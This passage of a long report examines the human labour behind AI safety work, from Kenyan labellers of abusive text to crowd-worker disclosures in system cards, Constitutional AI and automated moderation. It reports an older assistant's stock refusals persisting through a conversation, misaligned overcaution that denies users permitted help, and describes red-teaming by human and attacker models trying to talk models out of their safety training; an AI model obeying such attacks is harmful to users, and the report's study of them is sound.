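Safety researchers also reply that the argument is aimed at the wrong people. The Kenyan labels went into a filter that made ChatGPT's output less offensive, and nobody needs such a filter to stop a machine from escaping human control. Perrigo's account of OpenAI's motives supports this reply, since it describes GPT-3 as "a difficult sell" because it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. "Who Sees the Dark for AI?" also supports it, since the essay uses "safe AI" to mean a chatbot that refuses and filters, and never mentions extinction.

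This is a good defence of the safety camp, except in the case of the Redwood contractors, who read and wrote mostly milder descriptions of violence for research on catastrophic risk. It doesn't defend OpenAI, because a worker who can't sleep is no better off for learning that the text served product safety. If anything, the commercial purpose makes the treatment harder to excuse, because OpenAI could expect to earn money from the result.

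The reply also raises a problem for people who fear powerful AI. If the filter helped turn a model that was hard to sell into a popular product, it would have helped OpenAI raise money for stronger models, and cheap data work would have contributed to the race that many in the safety camp wanted to slow.

Some in the ethics camp also link exploited labour to the development of harmful AI. In a social media post, Gebru shared an argument from Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver who campaigned for better working conditions. Williams argues that companies would develop fewer harmful AI systems if they could exploit less labour, because the systems would no longer be profitable. People in both camps could therefore want data work to cost more, even though they disagree about which systems are harmful.

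But Williams's argument works only where labour is a large part of the cost. OpenAI's whole labelling project cost about $150,000, so doubling its price would hardly have delayed ChatGPT. TIME describes the labels as vital to OpenAI, so a collective refusal to do the work could have had more effect. Workers at other contractors would also have had to refuse, and Hanna told Hendrix that organising across borders is very hard when conditions and management differ so much between countries.

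### The critics also wanted cleaner output

The ethics camp had complained about toxic output for years before TIME's report, and the better filters that "Stochastic Parrots" called for would have needed more human readers. *The AI Con* repeats the complaint. One of its examples is Galactica, a science model that Meta took offline in 2022 after three days, partly because users could easily get it to produce toxic text that looked academic. Another is apps that "undress" people in photographs. Bender and Hanna write that the image collections behind these apps include child sexual abuse material and are too large for anyone to check every image.

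Companies can fairly argue that they can't produce clean output and checked data unless someone looks at harmful material. The reporters who publicised the Kenyan case took this argument seriously. Perrigo told Columbia Journalism Review that OpenAI had "very good reason" to want a chatbot that was not hateful or sexually abusive, and Popular Science called the filters "helpful and necessary" in the same article that described the workers' distress.

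"Who Sees the Dark for AI?" accepts the filter but objects to the conditions of the workers who label harmful text. It therefore avoids the contradiction of demanding the filter while condemning all human labelling of such text. It asks companies to record the risks to workers as carefully as they record the risks of a model, and says the point is "not to make AI less safe". Its remedies include informed consent, a real right to refuse, limits on exposure, rotation between tasks, realistic quotas, living wages, collective bargaining and care that continues after the contract ends.

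Other critics object to the product itself. Paris Marx, a technology writer, told Popular Science that "this is the model of AI development that these companies have chosen", and that changing it would mean upending their goals. Bender and Hanna approve of machine learning tools that are built for a narrow purpose, thoroughly tested and trained on suitable data, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans. Developers who chose their training data carefully would have less disturbing material to remove from it.

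This position is consistent, but it would require much more than the essay does. It would probably rule out general chatbots like ChatGPT, along with whatever good they do. Carefully chosen data would not remove every need for a filter either, because some users would still type abusive requests. Mathenge and his colleagues were proud of having made ChatGPT safer, so the essay's demand for better conditions is closer to what these workers said they wanted.

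### What better conditions would have cost

Some of the harm is part of the technique. A filter that learns from human labels needs people to read harmful examples, and paying them well does not change that. The rest came from decisions that OpenAI and Sama could have made differently:

| Harm to workers | Built in or a choice | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to read abusive text | Built in while filters depend on human labels | Fewer examples, or machines that do more of the labelling |
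| The same person reads it all day | Choice | Lower quotas, rotation and more staff |
| Pay around or below a receptionist's minimum | Choice | Higher wages, which the client could require in the contract |
| Counselling is scarce or shallow | Choice | Paid time with trained therapists, during the job and afterwards |
| Workers cannot make an informed decision or refuse | Choice | A clear warning before they start and a right to decline without penalty |

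The cost of raising pay is the easiest to estimate. At about $240 a month each in basic salary and bonuses, 36 labellers cost $8,640 a month, so doubling their pay would have added $43,200 over five months. That is equal to 29% of the $150,000 that OpenAI says the contracts were worth. At double pay, an agent would have earned about $2.46 an hour before commission, well above the minimum wage for a receptionist.

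Reducing each person's exposure would have cost more. If Sama had also hired 36 more people to halve everyone's daily reading, 72 labellers on double pay would have cost $34,560 a month. A full-time therapist on ten times an agent's old pay would have added $2,400. The total is $28,320 a month more than the original wages, or $141,600 over five months, not counting any extra desks or supervisors. That would have nearly doubled OpenAI's bill, but it was still a minor sum for a company that trained large language models.

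Hiring twice as many people would have halved the amount of abuse each person read without reducing the total. That is an improvement if harm rises steeply with long hours, as many people assume, but studies of moderators have not settled whether it does. Money could have secured fair pay, shorter exposure and proper care with some certainty, but it could only have reduced the risk of injury.

Some choices about pay would have cost almost nothing to change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, a moderator testified that workers could lose money for missing performance targets even when the content was complex and unclear. Sama's labellers on the OpenAI project also earned commission based partly on speed. A contractor that pays people to hurry through descriptions of abuse makes the work worse for them than the technique requires, and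 may also get less reliable labels.

Public pressure can force such changes. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan advocate for data workers, argues in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that "naming and shaming" works where laws do not, because companies fear bad publicity for their products. Sama raised its basic pay and lengthened its contracts after Muldoon and colleagues presented their findings. But companies can also respond to bad publicity by withdrawing from the work, which hurts the labellers. Sama may have done this when it dropped OpenAI.

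The same danger exists on a larger scale when a contractor depends on a few big clients. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI and the Exploitation of Kenyan Workers* (2026) describes workers at Sama who reviewed raw footage from Meta's camera glasses, much of it extremely graphic, with little or no mental health care. When Meta ended its contract and Sama laid off workers en masse, those workers no longer had to watch the footage but lost their wages. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union campaign for fair pay and transparent contracts. Workers can benefit from those only while they still have the job.

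## What AI companies said and disclosed about their data workers

An AI company can require its contractors to pay data workers decently and limit their exposure to disturbing material, but outsiders can hold the company to those terms only if they know them. Since 2022, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published promises about data workers, mostly in the technical reports or system cards released with a new model to describe its training, abilities and risks. The promises are short and contain hardly any numbers.

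### OpenAI's terms for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after TIME's article. The system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* has a short passage on the people who wrote and ranked answers for human feedback training (RLHF). OpenAI said that it followed industry best practice with all of them, and that they could opt out of tasks they found unpleasant, earned a market wage, and had ways to discuss their work or refuse it.

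For ordinary tasks, OpenAI used software, including its own moderation filter, to remove sensitive text before workers saw it. If the Kenyan labels were used to build that filter, which seems likely, workers in Nairobi had read abusive text partly to spare other data workers from reading it. For sensitive tasks, OpenAI relied on measures from its vendors, such as compulsory breaks, blurred or grey images, and project categories clear enough that workers knew what material to expect. It also surveyed vendor-managed workers about their wellness and regularly discussed support with the vendors.

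Some of these measures would have helped at Sama, whose leaders claimed not to know that the work was affecting people. They might have learned this from a regular survey. Blurring images does not help workers who read text. The promise to pay a market wage is weak, because a market wage is whatever local employers pay for similar work. Sama could have argued that $1.32 an hour met that standard in Nairobi.

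The GPT-4 passage doesn't name the vendors or countries, or give the length of the breaks or the survey results. OpenAI had apparently relied on Sama's word about similar terms, and the surveys are the only sign in the passage that it had since found a better way to check.

### DeepMind and the living wage

In November 2022, before TIME's report, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described how it had changed the way its researchers commissioned "data enrichment", the Partnership on AI's term for labelling, rating and similar tasks. DeepMind had worked on the changes with the coalition, which had warned about precarious data work. Researchers were to choose a suitable way of paying and ensure that every worker earned more than the local living wage. They also had to run a pilot, pick suitable workers, write tested instructions and set up regular communication with the workers. The project produced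 a table of local living wages, a comparison of vendors and a checklist for good instructions to help researchers do this.

The Partnership on AI coalition also has a guide for clients choosing a contractor, which lists labour standards, clear benefits, transparent pricing and a base wage among the things to consider. Researchers who order labels through a web page might not otherwise think about these.

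Google said in its December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that the data it collected met DeepMind's best practices, and that all data enrichment workers earned at least a local living wage. This is a much better promise than OpenAI's market wage, and would have raised the basic salary of OpenAI's labellers in Kenya unless Sama had counted the bonus for explicit content towards the living wage. Outsiders could check the promise against published living-wage figures if they knew where the workers were and what they earned, but Google's passage gives neither. DeepMind's rules also don't limit how much harmful material a person may see.

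Google has a separate set of wellness standards, which it calls minimum expectations, for suppliers of "sensitive content moderation". It defines this work as reviewing graphic, violent, sexual or egregious material for its products and services. The standards could well cover someone who labels violent text for a toxicity filter, but probably not someone who ranks harmless answers under an impossible quota.

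Even if an AI company promises to follow a good standard, the promise does little for data workers if the subcontractors that hire them don't know about it. CWA, an American communications union, describes data work as passing through long chains of suppliers and online platforms. It gives the example of Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google but works for Telus, a vendor.

### The crowd-worker paragraph in Anthropic's cards

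Anthropic's system cards have included nearly the same paragraph about "crowd workers" since the one for Claude 4 in May 2025. In it, Anthropic says it finds these workers through data work platforms, and that they choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. It says it will work only with platforms that share its "belief in providing fair and ethical compensation to workers", are committed to safe workplaces regardless of location, and follow its wellness standards for crowd workers.

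The 2025 Claude 4 card said the standards were in Anthropic's Inbound Services Agreement, a supplier contract published on its website. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the clause, which required crowd-work contractors to meet Anthropic's "minimum expectations" but only to "consider implementing" its best practices. The clause also said that a copy of the standards "can be found here", or that Anthropic would give contractors one on request.

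Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 still referred to the Inbound Services Agreement. The wording had changed by April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview placed the standards in "our procurement contracts". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cite the standards in the same way. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records the Opus 4.8 citation on its page *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*.

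| Card | Date | Where the card places the wellness standards | Does its list of data sources include labelling services and paid contractors? | Pages on model welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Inbound Services Agreement | Yes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Inbound Services Agreement | Yes | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Procurement contracts | No | 39 |
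| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Procurement contracts | No | 27 |

The new wording makes an already vague promise harder to check, because a reader can look up a named agreement but not "procurement contracts". The change may be only a legal formality. The standards could be the same as before, and individual contracts might even bind platforms more tightly than a general agreement.

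Other parts of the cards also became less explicit about human labour. Up to Opus 4.6, they listed data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training sources and RLHF among the methods. The Mythos Preview card lists public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and describes later training only as aligning the model with the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for it. "Private datasets" may include what contractors produce, and the same card's paragraph on crowd workers shows that people were still doing the work.

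Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's long review of their card, covered the section on training in one sentence, saying it had not meaningfully changed. The crowd-worker wording is therefore probably the same, though a reviewer looking for news about a powerful model could easily miss a changed phrase about procurement.

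Anthropic used to disclose far more about its data workers. In their 2022 red-teaming paper, Ganguli and colleagues reported the workers' platforms, country and pay, and the results of a survey of reviewers' moods. By 2025 the company was publishing none of this for the workers behind its main product. Scientific papers have to describe their methods, and a single project is easier to describe than a large supply chain. But the earlier paper shows that Anthropic can publish such details without revealing what any individual worker wrote.

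### What outsiders can check

A comparison of the three companies' statements shows how few of them an outsider could prove false:

| Subject | OpenAI's GPT-4 card (2023) | Google's Gemini report (2023) | Anthropic's cards (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A market wage | At least a local living wage | "Fair and ethical compensation", with no figure |
| Countries and contractors | Neither named | Neither named | Neither named |
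| Limits on exposure | Breaks and a right to opt out, with no maximum hours | None in the passage on data workers | Left to wellness standards that the cards do not reproduce |
| Checks | Wellness surveys, with no results | No outside audit mentioned | No outside audit mentioned |

Naming the contractors would make the biggest difference, because reporters and researchers could then find the workers and interview them. Without names, readers have to trust that Anthropic chose its platforms well. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates online labour platforms, found no evidence at most of the platforms it studied of policies to ensure that all workers earned the local minimum wage, though it found that seven monitored and addressed health and safety risks. The missing evidence does not prove that workers earned less than the minimum, and Anthropic may use only the better platforms.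 But when most platforms cannot show that they pay the legal minimum, a client that promises fair pay should say which ones it uses.

Published standards do not guarantee that workers are warned before they see the material, either. *Locating Risk* found that telling crowd workers about the risks of their tasks "remains ad hoc". It also notes that the usual frameworks for documenting AI mainly cover systems, datasets and crowd-work infrastructure, and do not directly address risks to workers' well-being. A system card can therefore be thorough by the field's standards and still omit these workers.

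Companies do not always give details about their data workers when asked directly. In April 2025, Anthropic (2025) answered a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, on how AI developers manage risk. The OECD asked whether the company provided information about its training data, including where it got its annotation. Anthropic referred readers to the model report on its website for "information about Training Data" and did not mention annotators in its answer. A company could complete the questionnaire without giving any facts about its data workers.

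Anthropic may nonetheless be more open than many others. ConductAtlas lists the crowd-worker clause as unique among the 343 platforms it tracks. This is weak evidence, since a model wrote the site's analysis and many of those platforms may not train AI. Still, it suggests that criticising only the companies that say something could encourage companies to stay silent, because people can quote a company's promises back to it.

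### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to remove that advantage by putting the same questions to every company. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models leads it, with researchers from other universities. The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators for one major model each. Seven were about data labour:

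- whether the developer used human labour to create data
- who employed the workers
- where they were
- what they earned
- what instructions they received
- what protections they had
- which third parties were involved

The developers earned 12 of the 70 points available, or 17%. Half of those points went to BLOOMZ, an open model developed by a large public research collaboration and hosted by Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta got two points each, OpenAI and Stability AI got one each, and the other five developers, including Google and Amazon, got none. Google scored zero even though DeepMind had published its living-wage policy eleven months earlier, because the index covered only what Google had disclosed about one model, PaLM 2. That rule was sensible, since a general policy does not show what happened on a given project.

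The average score across all 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall came from a major revision of the questions and a different set of companies, so the fall is not a precise measure of lost openness.

The revision also condensed the questions on labour. Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic contains three indicators about new data made by people, covering the five largest sources, the instructions given to them, and the workers' treatment. To earn the point for treatment, a developer has to disclose pay, name any country with at least a quarter of the workers, and describe their protections. In 2023 a company could earn a point for describing protections even if it did not disclose wages.

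Anthropic got no points on any of the three. On sources, it told the assessors that it used its own teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that further details were proprietary. On treatment, the assessors acknowledged "significant information" about protections, but Anthropic had disclosed nothing about pay. Because the point was all-or-nothing, Anthropic scored the same as a company that publishes nothing about its workers would.

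The argument for secrecy is somewhat convincing for vendors, since a rival could learn from a list of them what kinds of data Anthropic was buying. It is much less convincing for pay, because Anthropic could publish the lowest hourly wage in each country without naming a vendor or revealing what anyone was labelling, and a rival would learn very little from it.

Under the new scoring, a developer can earn the point for workers' treatment by disclosing that it does not know how they are treated. This rewards honesty, and such an admission would be useful to critics. But a company that never asked its contractors how workers were treated could outscore one that wrote wellness standards and did not disclose wages.

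A point also does not mean that working conditions are good. The assessors' example answer describes an imaginary vendor that pays Kenyan workers 15,000 shillings a month and protects them from toxic content. That wage is just over half of what Sama calculated as a living wage in 2023 and less than the basic salary of the OpenAI labellers, yet a developer that reported it would earn full marks. The index measures only whether outsiders have the facts they need to object.

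### Crowd workers and model welfare

Anthropic's cards also discuss whether the model itself might have welfare worth protecting. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the section on crowd workers is two sentences (66 words), while the section on model welfare is 27 pages. Model welfare also has a paragraph in the executive summary and a list of interview questions in an appendix.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk made the philosophical complaint before these cards were published, in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They argued that the debate about robots' rights focuses on first-world problems and neglects urgent ones, such as the exploitation of human labour. They also argued that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights, because they are artefacts through which people act on one another. If they are right about that, everything a company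 writes about a model's welfare is a mistake, however it treats its workers.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic writes that it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally, and that it thinks trying to find out is increasingly important. A critic could argue that crowd workers should come first, because nobody doubts that they have such interests. But a company can study its model and disclose what its data workers earn at the same time, since publishing a wage table would take a few hours and would not delay any experiments on the model.

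The system cards give little support to the idea that concern for models has displaced concern for workers. Between November 2025 and April 2026 the section on model welfare grew from four pages to 39, while the crowd-worker paragraph, already only two sentences long, stayed the same length. The reference to the Inbound Services Agreement had disappeared by the time of the 39-page assessment, but nothing connects the two changes. A system card also describes a model, so it will naturally contain more about the model than about the people who helped to train it.

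The difference between how Anthropic reported on the model's welfare and on its crowd workers' is harder to defend. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances, looked for signs of distress during training and use, and tested which tasks it preferred. It also published assessments by Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, and by a clinical psychiatrist. For Mythos 5.1, it reported that negative emotion in the model's output during use came almost entirely from failed tasks. Researchers have not separated the causes of human moderators' distress as clearly. The paragraph on the crowd workers paid to attack the model contains no interviews, survey or outside assessment, so readers learn less about how the work affects them than about how content the model seems from its output.

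Anthropic asked its reviewers such questions in 2022. Someone other than Anthropic or the platforms could run a similar survey of today's crowd workers, including people who have quit, and the results would fit on a page or two of the next card.

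## Experiments that replace human labellers with AI feedback

The harm-shifting argument depends on companies needing people to read and label harmful text. AI feedback may remove that need. It works like RLHF, except that a model guided by written principles makes some or all of the comparisons people would otherwise make. If a model can do this work, a company can make its chatbot harmless without paying anyone to read descriptions of abuse. Anthropic published the best-known test of this idea in December 2022, a month before TIME's report on the Kenyan labellers.

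### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels to mark which answers were harmful. They wrote a "constitution" of short principles in ordinary English. They began with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it readily answered harmful requests. The training had five steps:

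1. Critique. The researchers gave the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommended an app. They then asked it to find what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invaded the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
2. Revision. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking. The model went through critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
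3. Fine-tuning. The researchers trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones so that it stayed useful.
4. AI comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" then picked the better one according to a principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
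5. Reinforcement learning. The researchers mixed these choices with human choices about helpfulness, then trained a preference model and the assistant as in RLHF.

The researchers also trained the preference model on the feedback model's confidence in each choice. If the feedback model gave option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, they rescaled the two to add up to 1 and used A's new value, 0.75, as the target. In a variant, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It then gave almost all the probability to one option every time, so the researchers capped that probability at 60%. Without the cap, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

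The critiques were the weakest part of the method. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers nearly as well without them. Still, the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content.

### What the experiment found

Crowd workers judged the finished models by chatting with two at a time and choosing the better reply. At any given level of helpfulness, they found the assistants trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human judgements of harm. Anthropic's older assistant often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal, and could then keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. The new one almost always explained its objection. Too much training made it harsh, or filled its replies with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

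The comparison was slightly unfair to human feedback. In these tests, Anthropic told the crowd workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection to one that dodged the question. The people who labelled data for the older assistant had been told only to pick the more harmless answer, so they had rewarded dodging. Some of the new assistant's lead therefore came from better instructions, and human labellers with the same instructions might have narrowed it. But the reply to the harm-shifting argument only requires AI feedback to be good enough, not better than human feedback, and on this evidence it was good enough.

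The experiment reduced the human work on harmful text without ending it:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Write prompts to provoke harmful answers, for the revisions and comparisons | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Write more such prompts, for reinforcement learning | None | 491,142 |
| Compare answers for harmlessness, for training | None | 182,831 |
| Compare answers for helpfulness, for training | 135,296 | None |
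| Compare the finished models | 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness | None |

The biggest saving in human labour was in the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which would have taken people about 3,000 hours at one a minute. The feedback model in the main version was also not trained on human labels of harm, so its judgements were based on ordinary text and a few worked examples.

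Most of the remaining human work was on helpfulness and probably not distressing. But the human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful responses came from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming experiments, in which crowd workers had spent many hours trying to make a model say something vile. Nobody had to write new ones for training, though testing harmlessness required more people to do the same work. Models wrote about three-quarters of the prompts for the revisions and all the extra ones for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the method was coming to need human attacks only as a starting point.

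### The reasons Anthropic gave

Bai and colleagues listed four motives: to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, to build an assistant that explained its refusals, to write principles that outsiders could read, and to change a model's objectives without collecting new human labels each time. The first motive comes from the safety camp's concern that people may be unable to check the work of a machine more capable than they are. The researchers included scale and speed among their motives, and implied cost by remarking that AI supervision may be more efficient.

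Bai and colleagues do not list the welfare of workers among their motivations. They mention it once, near the end, where they write that developers may no longer need "an army of human red teamers" for "rather unsavory work".

Anthropic gave it more prominence the next spring. Its *Constitutional AI*, a short policy memo from April 2023, said the method took much less time and money than collecting tens of thousands of human labels and spared crowd workers "potentially offensive model outputs". In May, Anthropic publicly explained the constitution behind its chatbot Claude and said one shortcoming of having people compare responses was that they might have to deal with "disturbing outputs". Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* explicitly connected this to cheap labour, saying that nobody needed to see such things, let alone for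 $1.50 an hour.

TIME's report came out between the paper and the memo, and may have influenced what Anthropic chose to emphasise. But the company had surveyed its reviewers' moods in 2022, so it already knew about the issue before the report. A worker who is spared a description of torture benefits whatever the company's motive. The motive matters more when welfare and efficiency conflict, because a company that automates for speed has no reason to automate unpleasant jobs that people still do faster or better.

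### GPT-4 as a content moderator

Constitutional AI replaced the ranking of answers, which the Kenyan workers did not do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes a way to automate work much closer to theirs. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples, then GPT-4 labels the same examples from the rule alone. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the rule and try again. Once satisfied, they can use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper filter.

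Under the new method, a few policy experts would read a small sample, and GPT-4 would do the bulk labelling that OpenAI had bought from Sama. OpenAI said the method cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours, and that it could "relieve the mental burden of a large number of human moderators". Only a year earlier, OpenAI's researchers had found that adding synthetic text with automatic labels made their filter worse.

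According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?*, GPT-4 did better than moderators with light training but worse than experienced ones. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* describes it as roughly equal to the lightly trained group. Sama's labellers had months of daily practice, so they may have been more accurate than GPT-4. A company could still have thought the difference too small to justify the harm to them or the expense.

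OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the method, which anyone who paid for access to GPT-4 could use. Lilian Weng, one of its developers, told Semafor that "you don't need to recruit a large group of human moderators". Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* treats the post as a pitch for saving labour and cost. Saving money is compatible with protecting moderators, since platforms don't have to pay for the hours that moderators no longer spend reviewing abuse.

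### How well models label harmful material now

Trained specialists still outperformed models at reviewing social media videos in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The study compared six models with professional reviewers at Zefr, a firm that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. The 1,500 videos covered drugs and alcohol, death and war, and content for children. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a reviewer catches most of the risky videos and raises few false alarms. People scored 0.98 out of 1 and the best models 0.91. Human review cost $974, compared with $28 for one of the two best models.

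The models' mistakes were often crude. Every model put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two took a lawn-care firm's "grass dealer" for a drug dealer. The models generally did worse in languages other than English. However, the comparison favours the human reviewers, because the correct answers were their own labels after a senior colleague had checked a sample. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also several generations old.

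Ordinary annotators are an easier standard to meet, partly because they disagree so much with each other. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people who labelled posts about American elections agreed with each other less than the models did, and their demographics affected their labels. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two models rate 80 samples for safety. The models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that models also disagree, with any two of those it tested giving conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples.

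High agreement can also be misleading when nearly everything in a test is harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model with two experts on whether a chatbot acting as a counsellor had given a harmful reply. They agreed on 78% to 87% of samples, which sounds good. Researchers often correct such figures for luck with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

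Two judges who each label 85% of samples harmful at random will agree 74.5% of the time. If two real judges with the same rates agree 83% of the time, their kappa is only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model in *MHSafeEval* scored between 0.33 and 0.39. It caught over 90% of the replies that the experts thought harmful, so its weakness was probably false alarms.

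GPT-4o did better in *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, with a kappa of 0.64 against 18 bilingual annotators. Many disagreements were about borderline cases. *BabelSafe* (2026) found the same pattern across 13 language settings. Its annotators agreed with a model's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% on chatbot responses designed to be borderline.

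These projects also show how the division of labour has changed. *IndicSafe* used human labels for 3,000 outputs, a twentieth of the total, to check whether GPT-4o could label the rest reliably. A few years earlier, a project of that kind would probably have needed people to read far more of them. Human labels can still improve results. *Paved with True Intents* replaced a dataset's existing labels with new human ones, and its classifier's F1 score rose from 0.800 to 0.811, a small gain for a company to weigh against the labellers' wages and distress. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) is more sceptical of automation. It tested models on material from ten human-labelled datasets, found weaknesses and recommended human oversight.

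### What the 2026 system cards leave to people

At the leading companies, models now do much of the work of attacking other models to test them. For its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had policy experts describe a fictional user's personality, aims and tactics. An older Claude model then played that user over a whole conversation and tried to steer the new model towards harm. In tests of hacking, another model imitated a human red teamer and could make up to 400 attempts. According to *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude also uses that document to produce many kinds of synthetic data for its own training.

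OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the fixed set of prompts that OpenAI used to test whether users could talk GPT-6 Astra out of its safety training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that its safety results come from automated tests, not from human evaluation or red teaming.

People still do some of this work. Anthropic's crowd workers compare answers, evaluate safety and attack the models, and OpenAI takes some of its hardest test requests from human red teamers. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts in every area they test, including child safety, self-harm and violent extremism. Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack Fable 5.1's protections against hacking, and testers at one of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on it. That work is difficult, but code that exploits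 a software flaw is unlikely to traumatise the testers.

Some of the reading of harmful material has evidently moved from crowd workers to specialists, who probably have better pay and more influence over their conditions. Neither company's card gives figures for how much each group reads. OpenAI's short section on data and training does not mention labellers, so a reader cannot tell whether models have replaced them or the card just leaves them out.

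Automating feedback also creates a safety problem. Bai and colleagues warned that developers who needed less human feedback might release models that people had not properly tested and observed. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly complained that Claude did most of the evaluating for that model's card. People who fear that a capable model could hide its aims have good reason to want humans reading its output. The safety camp would therefore lose some of the oversight it wants if it relied on AI feedback alone to answer the ethics camp.

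### Less exposure, harder cases or no job

The effect on workers depends on how a company divides cases between people and machines. Levi and colleagues suggest letting a model screen everything and having people check what it flags. In their category for death, injury and military conflict, 276 of 500 videos were risky. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 95% of these, and 86% of the videos it flagged were risky. Reviewers who checked its work would watch about 305 videos instead of 500, of which about 262 would be risky. They would watch 39% fewer videos overall but only 5% fewer risky ones, and those would be the ones the model had missed. As with active learning, the model would mostly remove the harmless videos between the risky ones.

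Another way is to let the model decide the clear cases alone and pass on only those it is unsure about. This could spare people much distressing material, because a plain description of child abuse is often easy to classify. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests systems that learn when to escalate a case to a person by weighing the cost of a human review against that of a mistake. In the paper's baseline, a review costs 64% as much as a mistake. If the reviewer is always right, escalation is then worthwhile only when the model's chance of being wrong is above 64%. A company could include the reviewer's distress in the cost of a review, and people would then see fewer cases.

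The cases left for people would be harder to judge, though not necessarily more graphic. OpenAI predicted in 2023 that people would concentrate on "complex edge cases", and many of these may be dull disputes about wording. Others would be both hard to judge and horrible, like the ambiguous rape story that a worker in Nairobi referred to OpenAI, which is the kind of case a model would pass to a person. A reviewer who gets only such cases needs more time for each, so a quota set when the material was mixed would do more harm than before.

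The effect on workers' income has the least evidence. The Decoder speculated that moderators might lose their jobs instead of moving to edge cases, but none of these studies followed workers whom a model had replaced. Companies have a clear incentive to replace them, since Zefr's reviewers cost about 35 times as much as the cheaper of the two best models, and the difference is largely wages.

Successful automation would have affected the Kenyan labellers' income in much the same way as the end of OpenAI's contracts. If it had come before the work began, it would also have spared them most of the texts. For those already hurt, its only benefit would have been to prevent further exposure. A company could spend some of the savings on redundancy pay, retraining or treatment for former labellers, but neither Anthropic's memo nor OpenAI's post proposed this.

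## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from workers

Critics in the ethics camp argue that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, and they blame these warnings for some of the neglect of data workers. This distraction argument is older than TIME's report on the Kenyan labellers, and researchers can test part of it.

### From sentient machines to extinction

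In October 2022, Williams, Miceli and Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, published *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* in the magazine Noema. A Google engineer had recently claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, and the story had reached late-night television. The three wrote that while the public worried about sentient machines, large numbers of underpaid people were labelling data and moderating videos. They argued that talk of sentient machines "only distracts us from holding [the companies] accountable".

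They thought public attention mattered because shame can cost a company revenue. Workers without a union, who cannot afford to lose their jobs, have few other ways to put pressure on an employer. Public attention can expose conditions like those at Sama, where Meta's moderators had 50 seconds to judge a video, however long or disturbing it was.

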